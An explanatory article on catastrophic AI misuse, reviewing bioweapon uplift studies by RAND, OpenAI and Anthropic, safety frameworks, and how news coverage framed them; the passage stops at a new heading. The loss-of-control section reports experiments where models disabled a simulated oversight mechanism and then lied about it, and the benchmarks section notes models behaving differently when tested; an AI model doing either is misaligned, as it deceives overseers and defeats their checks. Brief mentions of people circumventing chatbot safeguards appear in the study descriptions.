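# Public awareness of catastrophic AI misuse, and how expert critiques reach the public

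## What catastrophic misuse is and how the public hears about it

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an advanced AI system by people to cause mass casualties or very large-scale damage. Discussion centres on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Much of what the public hears concerns what a model could do in a test, whether its developer thought the result dangerous, and whether anyone outside the company agreed.

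### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by who or what is mainly responsible for the harm. In misuse, the person who uses the AI system as a tool is mainly responsible. The standard example of catastrophic misuse is a hypothetical lone attacker who starts an epidemic with a virus he could not have made without an AI system's help.

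Everyday misuse is common and well documented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes scammers who used cloned voices and deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video of a person) to trick executives into transferring millions. The intent is criminal, but the damage is limited to a company or a family. Accidents happen without bad intent, as when one AI system cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved airline passengers.

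Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions. The closest examples in Bengio and colleagues come from laboratory experiments in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. A computer intrusion that no human ordered is therefore a loss of control and not a misuse, even if the victim could not tell the difference. The distinction also matters for remedies, because banning a criminal's account does not stop a system from misbehaving when an honest user runs it.

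Writers disagree about how much harm counts as "catastrophic". Grey and Segerie apply the word once a harm affects roughly 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people. Companies use much lower thresholds. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, puts "severe harm" at around $100 billion of damage, according to Righetti (2025) in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Two news stories that warn of catastrophe can therefore refer to events of very different sizes.

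### Uplift and the comparison group

Much dangerous information was on the internet before chatbots existed, so a model that repeats it may change nothing. The important measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does a dangerous task with an AI model than with the internet and other ordinary means.

Suppose a company gives 100 novices its model and sets them a hard laboratory task, and 30 succeed. That figure is nearly useless without a comparison group, however alarming it sounds. If 28 of another 100 novices succeed with the internet alone, the model has added 2 percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of that size. If only 5 of the second group succeed, the model has added 25 points, and chance is a poor explanation. With only ten people in each group, three successes against one would prove very little. The wording matters too, because a rise from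 1% to 3% can be accurately described as "tripled" or as "two more people in a hundred", and newspaper readers will react differently to each.

The baseline problem arose in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), where volunteers without AI mostly completed the protocol successfully, leaving little room for AI to improve the completion rate. The same study calls uplift "not well defined" and hard to measure, because the right outcome to measure depends on which attacker one has in mind. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word presupposes an improvement that the evidence does not always show, and partly because safety researchers and researchers on workplace performance use it for different questions.

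### From the test to the news

A claim usually starts inside the company. Before releasing a model, the developer runs safety evaluations, which test whether the model has a dangerous capability or whether its safeguards work. Safeguards are the refusals, input and output filters, and account bans that stop people from using such a capability.

The developer then compares the results with its safety framework, a policy that states which capability levels trigger which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such a document in 2025. The levels, called capability thresholds, differ between developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had a "High" level for models that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and a "Critical" level for models that could open unprecedented new ones. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, numbered its levels,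 and the third meant a substantially increased risk of catastrophic misuse. Google DeepMind used "Critical Capability Levels", with an early-warning alert set below them.

A developer can activate safeguards without having found that a model crosses a threshold. During 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That result reflects the limits of the tests, but it is easy to misread as a finding that the models can provide such help, and a short headline has little space to explain the difference.

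The developer then publishes a system card (also called a model card), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that more detailed cards would let a wider range of experts contribute insights and suggest better methods. It compares three cards from the spring of 2025 with a reporting checklist that *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes for chemical and biological tests. Developers leave out some details deliberately, because a full account of a test could be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if published. A developer with weak evidence can give the same reason for withholding details, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether an omission reflects caution or weak evidence.

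Reporters typically get the story around the time of release, from the developer's announcement or a briefing. Most outside experts respond later because they need time to read the card, and few of them can repeat the work. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves, and that independent researchers often lack the money and computing power to study models as company staff do. Peer-reviewed research is slower still. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 experts, where one participant pointed out that the research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and had tested models created in 2022. Whatever such a study finds, people will be applying it to systems that it did not examine.

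### Question sets, red-teaming and controlled trials

The easiest safety evaluation to run is a benchmark, a fixed list of questions with known answers. Evaluators can run it on every new model and compare the scores with those of human experts. In one such test, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Such a score is good evidence of a model's knowledge but weaker evidence of what a person could do with the model. Multiple-choice questions allow shortcuts, some questions leak into the training data, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Results also depend heavily on how hard the questions are. Bengio and colleagues mention a 2025 AI system that placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved none of the problems in a professional one.

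Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing, also matters because written instructions do not fully convey it. Some benchmarks try to test it with troubleshooting questions, but answering them correctly is not the same as getting an experiment to work.

In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model. They can follow up a promising answer and adapt to the system, which a fixed list of prompts can't do, so the method is good at finding the worst a model will do. A single success proves that the model can fail, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the result depends on who is on the team, what instructions and access they have, and how many rounds of testing they do.

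Only a controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the two groups. Laws and treaties prevent these trials from involving actual weapons work, so researchers set harmless tasks that require similar skills, and readers have to accept that the tasks are similar enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists other problems. Members of the control group may use commercial AI tools at home, which would shrink the measured difference. Participants who share a laboratory may affect one another's results. Paying participants for success changes how hard they try and may tempt them to break the rules. Trials are also slow and expensive, so they tend to be small, and a newer model may be out before the results appear.

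Even a perfect trial would measure capability, not risk. To estimate the risk, Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit institute GovAI, models a lone attacker who causes an epidemic. He multiplies six quantities: how many people of a given background exist, what share could do the laboratory work, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would spread, and how many people would die if it did. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and also helped with planning, he estimates that the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. His 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals his central estimate without AI help. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model,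 and their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

Experts who disagree in public may well accept the same test result. They can still disagree about how many people would ever attempt catastrophic misuse, or whether a lack of laboratory skill was the real obstacle, and no benchmark settles either question.

### What was established by the end of 2025

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the fullest shared reference on the evidence. More than 100 experts helped prepare it, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It appeared in February 2026 but covers only research published before December 2025, so it leaves out models released in 2026.

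Bengio and colleagues treat it as established that general-purpose AI systems can supply detailed information relevant to developing biological weapons, help troubleshoot laboratory work, and match or beat experts on many benchmarks of relevant knowledge. They leave open how this affects the actual danger. An attacker would still need equipment and regulated materials and would have to carry out complex procedures, and experts dispute how far these obstacles continue to protect the public. The trials available to them had mixed results. Earlier ones found no effect or a small one, generally too small to distinguish from chance, while a more recent one found that a model without its safeguards helped substantially on tasks that stood in for weapons work. They asked for larger studies. A laboratory trial in 2026 found no clear benefit from using AI. It is also unsettled whether AI mainly helps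 novices or makes trained people more efficient.

Their account of cyberattacks rests on firmer evidence, because attacks happen all the time and leave traces. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using AI. In a competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, one AI system found 77% of the software vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted. By late 2025 there was at least one real incident in which AI did most of the work and people stepped in only at critical decisions, though no reported attack had run from start to finish without human help. It was unclear whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall. A rise in recorded attacks may reflect AI assistance or better detection. It was also unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more, since both can use the same tool to find a flaw.

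AI is already being misused for cyberattacks, but the net effect of that misuse is uncertain. For biological weapons, the dispute is over whether a demonstrated capability would lead to an attack at all. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable drew a moderate conclusion about biology that seems right: policymakers should not assume that impressive output means real-world ability, or that today's bottlenecks will hold.

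### What it means for the public to be aware

"Public awareness" is used loosely for several things. Strictly, awareness is having heard of an issue. Knowledge is understanding it correctly, for instance knowing that a company based its warning on a test it could not interpret with confidence. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked. Salience is how readily they think of the issue unprompted. A person can have one of these without another. Someone who has never thought about AI and biological weapons may sincerely tell a pollster that the idea worries her a great deal, then name rents and hospitals when asked what the government should deal with first.

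Communication researchers have studied salience for half a century under the name of agenda-setting, meaning that the more prominently the news covers an issue, the more important people think it is. The classic study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972), examined the 1968 US presidential election. McCombs and Shaw compared news content with voters' answers to an open question about the two or three main things the government should do something about. They argued that voters learn about issues in direct proportion to the emphasis the media place on them. *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* (McCombs) lists simple cues to an issue's importance, such as the lead story on page one, a large headline, and the opening item of a television newscast. The political scientist Bernard Cohen had observed in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to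 think but succeeds in telling them what to think about. A match between coverage and opinion does not by itself prove that the coverage came first, since editors also follow their readers.

Framing is how a story presents an issue. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how agenda-setting research moved towards framing as its focus shifted from the prominence of issues to the attributes that coverage gives them. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Agenda-setting theory* describes framing as nearly as important as the choice of topics. Reporters could use the same system card to write about a machine that helps terrorists, a company that took precautions, or a company that advertises its product by calling it dangerous. Every sentence in each story could be accurate. An expert's objection fits more easily into some of these stories than others. For example, doubts about the control group would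 fit naturally in the third story but hardly at all in the second.

Asking the same questions about each warning makes them easier to compare. What exactly did the developer or the researchers claim? What evidence did they have, and was there a comparison group? What did outside experts object to, and did they say it in a journal, a blog, a social media post or a quotation in the original news story? How long after the first headlines did the objection appear? And how much of the claim, the evidence and the objection appeared in the headline, which is all that many people will have read?

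## The first studies of chatbots and bioweapons, 2023 to 2024

By the end of 2023, the British and American governments had both taken up the idea that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody had yet published a test comparing people who used a chatbot with people who used only the internet.

### How the claim entered public debate

In spring 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, briefed White House officials on how AI might teach people to make dangerous viruses. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), he brought a box containing a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly. A chatbot had given him the recipe. Casagrande was executive chair of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. In a written statement to a Senate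 forum that December, he said the firm had been working with the developers of leading models since February (Casagrande, 2023).

The box showed that a model could give an expert like Casagrande a plausible list of ingredients. It did not test whether a search engine would have helped him as much, or whether a novice could have used what was in the tubes. Casagrande could also tell a good answer from a bad one, which a novice often can't. Bloomberg published its account in August 2024, more than a year after the officials had seen the box.

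An exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reached the public much faster. Researchers asked students to use chatbots to find out how to create and order a virus that could cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four candidate pathogens and offered guidance on methods, suppliers and outside help (Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues, 2024). The researchers concluded that chatbots would make such agents "widely accessible", even to people with little or no laboratory training. The journal *Science* ran a news story about the exercise, and many other reports followed.

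No group of students attempted the same task with the internet alone. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the early evidence, calls this baseline critical. Without it, the students' results could not show that the chatbots helped more than the internet would have. The exercise also involved only three groups of three or four students, and it covered only gathering information.

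In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that some steps in making a bioweapon required knowledge that people could not find with Google or in textbooks. He said current models could fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from those models, he saw a substantial risk that future ones would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years. Unlike the MIT researchers, Amodei compared models with search engines and textbooks, but he gave no results from people who had worked without a model, so the senators had to take the comparison on trust. His forecast concerned future models, so no test of 2023 models could check it.

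Governments still acted on the risk in late 2023. Before the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build, and the political and technology leaders who attended echoed the concern in a declaration. On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to test whether people could use their most advanced systems to produce biological or nuclear weapons. The companies had to report the results to the government but did not have to publish them.

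### RAND's red-team exercise

In January 2024, RAND, an American policy research organisation, published the missing comparison in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Mouton, Lucas and Guest list Amodei's testimony among the discussions and concerns they wanted to add evidence to.

RAND organised researchers into three-person teams, called cells, and had them play malicious groups planning a biological attack. The four scenarios included a doomsday cult and a private military company. For each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and two others also had a chatbot, a different one for each. That made twelve main cells, four without a chatbot and eight with one. Each cell had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member to write an attack plan. RAND did not name the two chatbots, which dated from the summer of 2023.

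Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan's biological and operational feasibility separately on a 9-point scale, where 1 meant unworkable and 9 meant flawless. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root to get a viability score. This method penalises plans with uneven scores, because a clever operation is useless if the biology fails. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, while a plan with 3 and 3 gets 3.0.

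Plans averaged 3.52 in the cells without a model and 3.30 in the cells with one, so the plans made with AI were 0.22 points worse. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. Cells with the first chatbot did slightly better than the internet-only cells and cells with the second did somewhat worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan was good enough for an attacker to carry out.

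This result is limited evidence because the exercise was small. By RAND's calculation, it could have detected a change of about one point, and detecting a real difference of 0.22 would have required a sample ten times larger. Each scenario also had only one internet-only cell, so one weak team could distort a whole comparison. That may have happened in the fourth scenario, where the internet-only cell used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of the exercise and scored lower than any other internet-only cell.

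Three additional cells showed how much the results depended on the people involved. Two cells, whose members had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, produced the worst and third-worst of the fifteen plans despite having access to models. The third, made up of people skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all. RAND examined the chat logs and attributed this result to careful reading of the scientific literature, rather than to the model or the team's skill with it. The score is also somewhat inflated, because only four experts assessed the plan and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

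Refusals also make the null result harder to interpret. The first chatbot refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. For those cells, the exercise partly measured the chatbot's safeguards rather than its knowledge. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because the second chatbot answered more willingly and its users did worse. Some of them lost time checking its answers.

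Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND was less careful in its publicity, presenting a failure to detect a difference as a finding that there was none. As Matthew Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about threats from technology, the report and its press release included the conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack. RAND's newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), described existing models as "not capable" of helping.

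### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

A week later, on 31 January 2024, OpenAI published a larger test of its own model, GPT-4. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described RAND's exercise as the only existing data point on whether a model improved on other resources. It presented OpenAI's study as an early version of a "tripwire", a test that would signal when a model required more caution.

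The researchers recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. They randomly assigned half of each cohort to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and GPT-4, which gave four groups of 25. The experts given GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students given GPT-4 used the ordinary version.

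Participants worked alone, in a supervised session of up to five hours, on five written tasks that covered the stages of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks so that the answers together would not form instructions for a single weapon. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which group it came from. Accuracy meant including the key steps, and completeness meant including the details needed to carry them out. The researchers also recorded the time taken and asked participants how difficult they found each task.

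Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. GPT-4 did not make anyone measurably faster, and innovation scores were low in every group. After a correction described below, none of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, not large enough to be conclusive.

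The study's design can't support the conclusion that models help experts more than novices, even though the experts gained more. The experts had a model that didn't refuse requests, while some students spent much of their time trying to get around their model's safeguards. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and the researchers declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

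Gryphon Scientific contributed to nearly all the early evidence. Casagrande co-authored the OpenAI study, and two of RAND's eight judges were affiliated with the firm. Peppin and colleagues found the firm involved in three of the four studies they reviewed. The public debate therefore drew on a narrow set of sources, but the evidence does not look designed to exaggerate the danger. The firm's chairman took test tubes to the White House, but the firm also helped produce the two most reassuring results of the period.

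### The dispute over statistical significance

OpenAI wrote in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if the company had tested only total accuracy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, centred a newsletter essay on that footnote. He argued that OpenAI had analysed its data wrongly, probably by accident, and that a proper analysis should leave readers "more worried than comforted".

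By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. This threshold is too lenient when they run many tests. OpenAI's study had five measures, five tasks and two cohorts, which allows up to 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect, 50 independent tests would still produce two or three "significant" results on average, with a 92% chance of at least one. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 50 tests, the threshold is 0.1%.

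The expert result shows what that does. Its significance depends on how widely individual scores varied, so suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation in each group of 25 was 1.5 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of 0.88 or more about 2% of the time. OpenAI's study text does not give the number of tests it corrected for, but the verdict would change as follows:

| Tests corrected for | Threshold | Smallest gap that counts as significant | Is a gap of 0.88 significant? |
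|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (experts' total accuracy) | 5% | 0.71 points | Yes |
| 10 (accuracy, on five tasks in two cohorts) | 0.5% | 1.14 points | No |
| 50 (all five measures, on five tasks in two cohorts) | 0.1% | 1.39 points | No |

The participants and their answers are the same in every row. Only the number of other questions the researchers asked has changed.

Marcus argued that the correction for multiple comparisons is meant for fishing expeditions, in which a scientist tries many unrelated comparisons and reports the one that worked. He saw no need for it here because OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether a model makes people more accurate. He added that on all five tasks, a larger share of experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it. By comparison, five coin flips all land heads about once in 32 tries.

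The coin argument is weaker than it looks, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger researchers, they would have raised its results on all five. Marcus also pointed to one task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, against one of the 25 without it. He called this "four times more likely", but the difference is only three people. If those five successes had been split at random between the two groups, the GPT-4 group would have received four or more of them about 17% of the time.

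OpenAI had a reasonable case for correcting for multiple tests. It ran many of them, and its appendix describes separate ones for each measure, task and cohort. Researchers who choose total accuracy as the main question only after seeing all the results make the error that the correction is meant to prevent. Marcus seems to accept some of this, since he asked for a follow-up with a single test registered beforehand. OpenAI also disclosed the uncorrected result, without which critics would have had little basis for challenging its analysis.

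However, the Bonferroni correction is a poor fit for a safety test. It reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, and it is stricter than necessary when the measures overlap, as accuracy and completeness surely do. OpenAI made much the same point, writing that missing a real danger could be far worse than raising a false alarm and that researchers needed statistical methods that reflect this. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the prominence OpenAI gave to the corrected result.

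Whichever threshold is used, a result that is not significant can still reflect a real effect. Under the same illustrative assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the expert gain runs from about 0.03 to 1.7 points. For students, it runs from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 1.1. These data are consistent with either a negligible benefit or a fairly large one. The most doubtful part of OpenAI's summary is therefore "at most", because groups of 25 were too small to establish that upper limit. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew how many points on this scale would make an attack more likely, so "mild" is also a judgement.

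Marcus was therefore right that the study was not reassuring, and the expert gain was probably real. His stronger suggestion, that the results should alarm people, depends on a link between written test scores and success in an attack, and the study did not establish one.

### Finding information and making something

Walsh's own objection, which would apply even if both studies had used perfect statistics, was that neither had asked anyone to make anything. RAND had tested whether people could write a plan, and OpenAI had tested whether they could find information. He thought both conclusions might therefore be overstated, including OpenAI's phrase about accuracy in "biological threat creation".

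This objection could support either side. A model might improve someone's written answers but be no help when their cells keep dying. Another might add little to an afternoon of searching but be very useful over months of failed experiments, when the user can describe each problem and ask what went wrong. The RAND and OpenAI studies could not have detected that kind of help. Controlled trials of practical laboratory work came later.

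Walsh also found a flaw in OpenAI's scoring. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps that depended on it, so someone who got nearly everything right could score about as low as someone who got nothing right. The rule makes sense for predicting success, because a missed step can ruin the whole attempt, but it discards information about where people failed and whether the model helped them there. Walsh was less accurate in writing that OpenAI had used a single threat scenario, since the five tasks involved different processes and biological agents.

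Finally, he considered who could do better studies. Readers will suspect a conflict of interest if companies pay for studies of their own products, but non-profit organisations and universities may not get access to unreleased or modified models, such as the version of GPT-4 that answered without refusing.

### What the news reports carried

The coverage of OpenAI's study was mostly reassuring. Bloomberg, as Marcus quoted it, reported that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk of helping people create biological threats. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator building ‘early warning system’ for AI biological weapon* also described a slight risk and added that the finding was not conclusive, but the second half of its headline was that OpenAI "says it probably won't happen". OpenAI had measured accuracy on a written test, which these reports presented as a level of risk and the headline presented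 as a forecast. The reports left out the distinction between finding information and making a weapon, which OpenAI had stated plainly in its summary and Walsh later made in print.

Gizmodo gave more numbers but changed their meaning by reporting an "8.8% increase in accuracy" for experts and 2.5% for students. Those percentages are shares of the 10-point scale, so 8.8% means 0.88 points. If the experts' average had risen from 5.00 to 5.88, their score would have improved by 17.6%, so Gizmodo's figures can make the effect look smaller than it was. Gizmodo also repeated OpenAI's statement that the differences were not statistically significant.

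The Verge, a general technology outlet, reported part of the statistical objection. It mentioned the footnote and the "statistically significant" advantage in total accuracy, but not the argument over which test was the right one. The blogger Ben Werdmuller quoted the passage with some sarcasm. A reader who saw "not statistically significant" in one outlet and "statistically significant" in another could not have known that both correctly described the same data.

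Doubts about OpenAI's motives spread more easily. Gizmodo suggested that the company wanted to ease concerns because it was under pressure from policymakers. Semafor repeated this in its 1 February report, under a subheading about OpenAI possibly downplaying concerns. A journalist can raise that doubt on the day of the announcement, without using statistics. The doubt is fair whenever a company tests its own product, but it doesn't show whether the company's numbers are right.

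At least one outlet, the trade site DailyAI, included RAND's caveat about the future, quoting Mouton's warning that later models might close the knowledge gap even though current ones had not.

The detailed critiques appeared elsewhere, and mostly later. Marcus wrote in his own newsletter. Walsh's article appeared in the *Bulletin* on 18 March, almost seven weeks after the study and too late for the first news stories. The only objections a general reader could find in those stories were the footnote, the suspicion about motive, and any caveats the reporters had repeated from the company's own text.

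### The complaint that headlines overstated the danger

Marcus thought the press had been too reassuring, but Lentzos and colleagues complained in the *Bulletin* in September 2024 that it had been too alarming. They cited a Vox headline that ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy" and a *New York Times* opinion piece on whether AI would save people or construct viruses to kill them. They argued that such headlines gave the impression that anyone who wanted sophisticated biological weapons could get them.

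Both complaints can be true because they concern different stories. The frightening headlines drew on demonstrations and warnings without comparison groups, while the reassuring ones reported a controlled study that was too small to justify reassurance.

Lentzos and colleagues argue mainly that information is not the hardest part of a biological attack. Living organisms change and react unpredictably to handling, so a would-be attacker faces long trial and error at every stage. The researchers consider skill a greater barrier than getting the materials, and reason that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if the work were simple. The figures in RAND's report fit this view. In a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, only 36 involved biological weapons, and the median death toll in those was zero. OpenAI's researchers had learned from their study that dangerous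 information was easier to find online than they expected. Since bioterrorism was still rare, this suggested to them that something else was holding attackers back.

History is good evidence that this kind of attack has been difficult, but weaker evidence about a tool that might reduce the difficulty, particularly if the tool can help with trial and error as well as facts. The argument also depends on many groups having tried. If few ever wanted such a weapon, the small number of attacks is weaker evidence that the work is hard. Lentzos and colleagues call the danger hypothetical, without claiming that it is zero, and ask for structured assessments in place of headlines.

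Peppin and colleagues reached a similar position by reviewing four published studies of chatbots. The MIT exercise did not compare using chatbots with using the internet alone, and the RAND and OpenAI studies found no significant effect. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but gave too little detail for outsiders to judge it. The reviewers concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concerns, and that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". They also warned that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible. Several of them worked for AI developers, including Cohere and Mistral, so some sceptics had a stake in the debate too.

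They are right to ask for a baseline and to recommend studying the whole chain of steps between an intention and an attack. But they conclude too much from the null results. They say the evidence suggests current models do not meaningfully increase the risk, but the two controlled studies could have detected only large effects. Their table lists OpenAI's result as "no statistically significant uplift" without mentioning the disputed correction. In the caption, they state that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but RAND found a decrease.

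Publication also lagged behind the release of new models. When Peppin and colleagues presented the final version of their review at a conference that opened on 23 June 2025, the newest chatbots in its table were still GPT-4 and Claude 3. Four days before the conference opened, Fortune (2025) had reported that OpenAI expected some of its upcoming models to reach the high-risk level for biological weapons in its safety framework. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, an essay RAND published at the end of that year, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They were writing about different systems from the two summer 2023 chatbots in RAND's earlier study, so their argument did not overturn its result.

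## Claude Opus 4 and the precautionary warnings of 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, because it could no longer rule out, based on its tests, that the model would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI published a similar warning in June and rated one of its products "High" for biological and chemical risk in July. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model was dangerous, and critics disputed whether the tests could have proved or ruled out the danger.

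### What "cannot rule out" means

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. Anthropic must apply its third level of safeguards, called ASL-3, to any model that has reached the threshold or that it has not shown to be far enough below it. It placed Opus 4 in the second group. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet know whether the model needed ASL-3, and that it might loosen the protections if further testing put the model below the threshold.

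Anthropic faced a choice like that of an airline that grounds a plane because an inspection could not show that a part was sound. The airline may not have found a fault, but it has decided that flying would be the worse mistake. Unnecessary safeguards cost money and block some legitimate biologists, but a lack of necessary ones could contribute to a mass killing. It can therefore be sensible for a company to act on a danger it considers unlikely, and the public could not tell from the new safeguards alone how likely Anthropic thought the danger was.

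Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. Any dangerous model should pass a rule-out test, so a failure is reassuring, but a pass does not prove that the model is dangerous. A rule-in test is harder, usually involves human participants, and aims to show that the model has the dangerous ability. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

The ASL-3 measures were narrow. Separate AI systems called classifiers scanned prompts and answers and blocked certain weapons-related material. More than 100 security controls protected the model from theft. Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under the older ASL-2 safeguards.

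### What the biological tests found

The most direct evidence came from a controlled trial of written plans. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. All participants made critical errors.

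Studies by RAND and OpenAI in early 2024 found no statistically significant difference between people who used AI and people who used only the internet. In Anthropic's trial, the Opus 4 group averaged 38 points higher than the internet-only group. Anthropic gave both averages as plus or minus 13 points. If that figure is the standard deviation among about nine people in each group, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce so large a gap.

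Anthropic judged the trial by the ratio between the two scores, which was 2.53. It had concluded that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The measured ratio was within the acceptable range, but with so few participants, the true ratio could be quite different. Under the same assumption about the 13 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 3.6, which extends above and below the 2.8 limit. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close for it to rule out the threshold.

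Other tests pointed in different directions:

| Test | Anthropic's limit | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks that the model did alone | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% on one, 72% on the other |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The expert average, 22.1% | Above the limit, like the previous model |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
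| Four sets of questions on laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

The 83% was the best of five attempts, a generous way to score, but it exceeded the level Anthropic had set for identifying a dangerous ability. The company wrote only that the two virology results increased its concern. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the model over three days. They saw substantially more risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but the model also made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. "Cannot rule out" is a fair summary of these mixed results, but readers could not tell how Anthropic had weighed a score above one limit against a score far below another.

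The Virology Capabilities Test became the best-known of these measures. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it to measure how well a model can troubleshoot virology laboratory procedures. Many questions include an image, and the writers aimed for problems that depend on tacit knowledge and whose answers are not online. In the version Anthropic used, a correct answer must select every true statement in a list and no false ones. With five statements, random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

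Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. The widely repeated figure that o3 outperformed 94% of experts comes from comparing each expert with the model on questions in that expert's field. TIME reported the scores and quoted Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the test, who said they made him a "little nervous" because almost anyone could now consult such an expert. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the best score on the test's text-only questions had more than quadrupled over that period.

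The experts' low scores show how hard the test is, but o3 still got more than half of it wrong. The test did not measure how much the wrong answers would slow a novice down.

### Two critiques of the same reports

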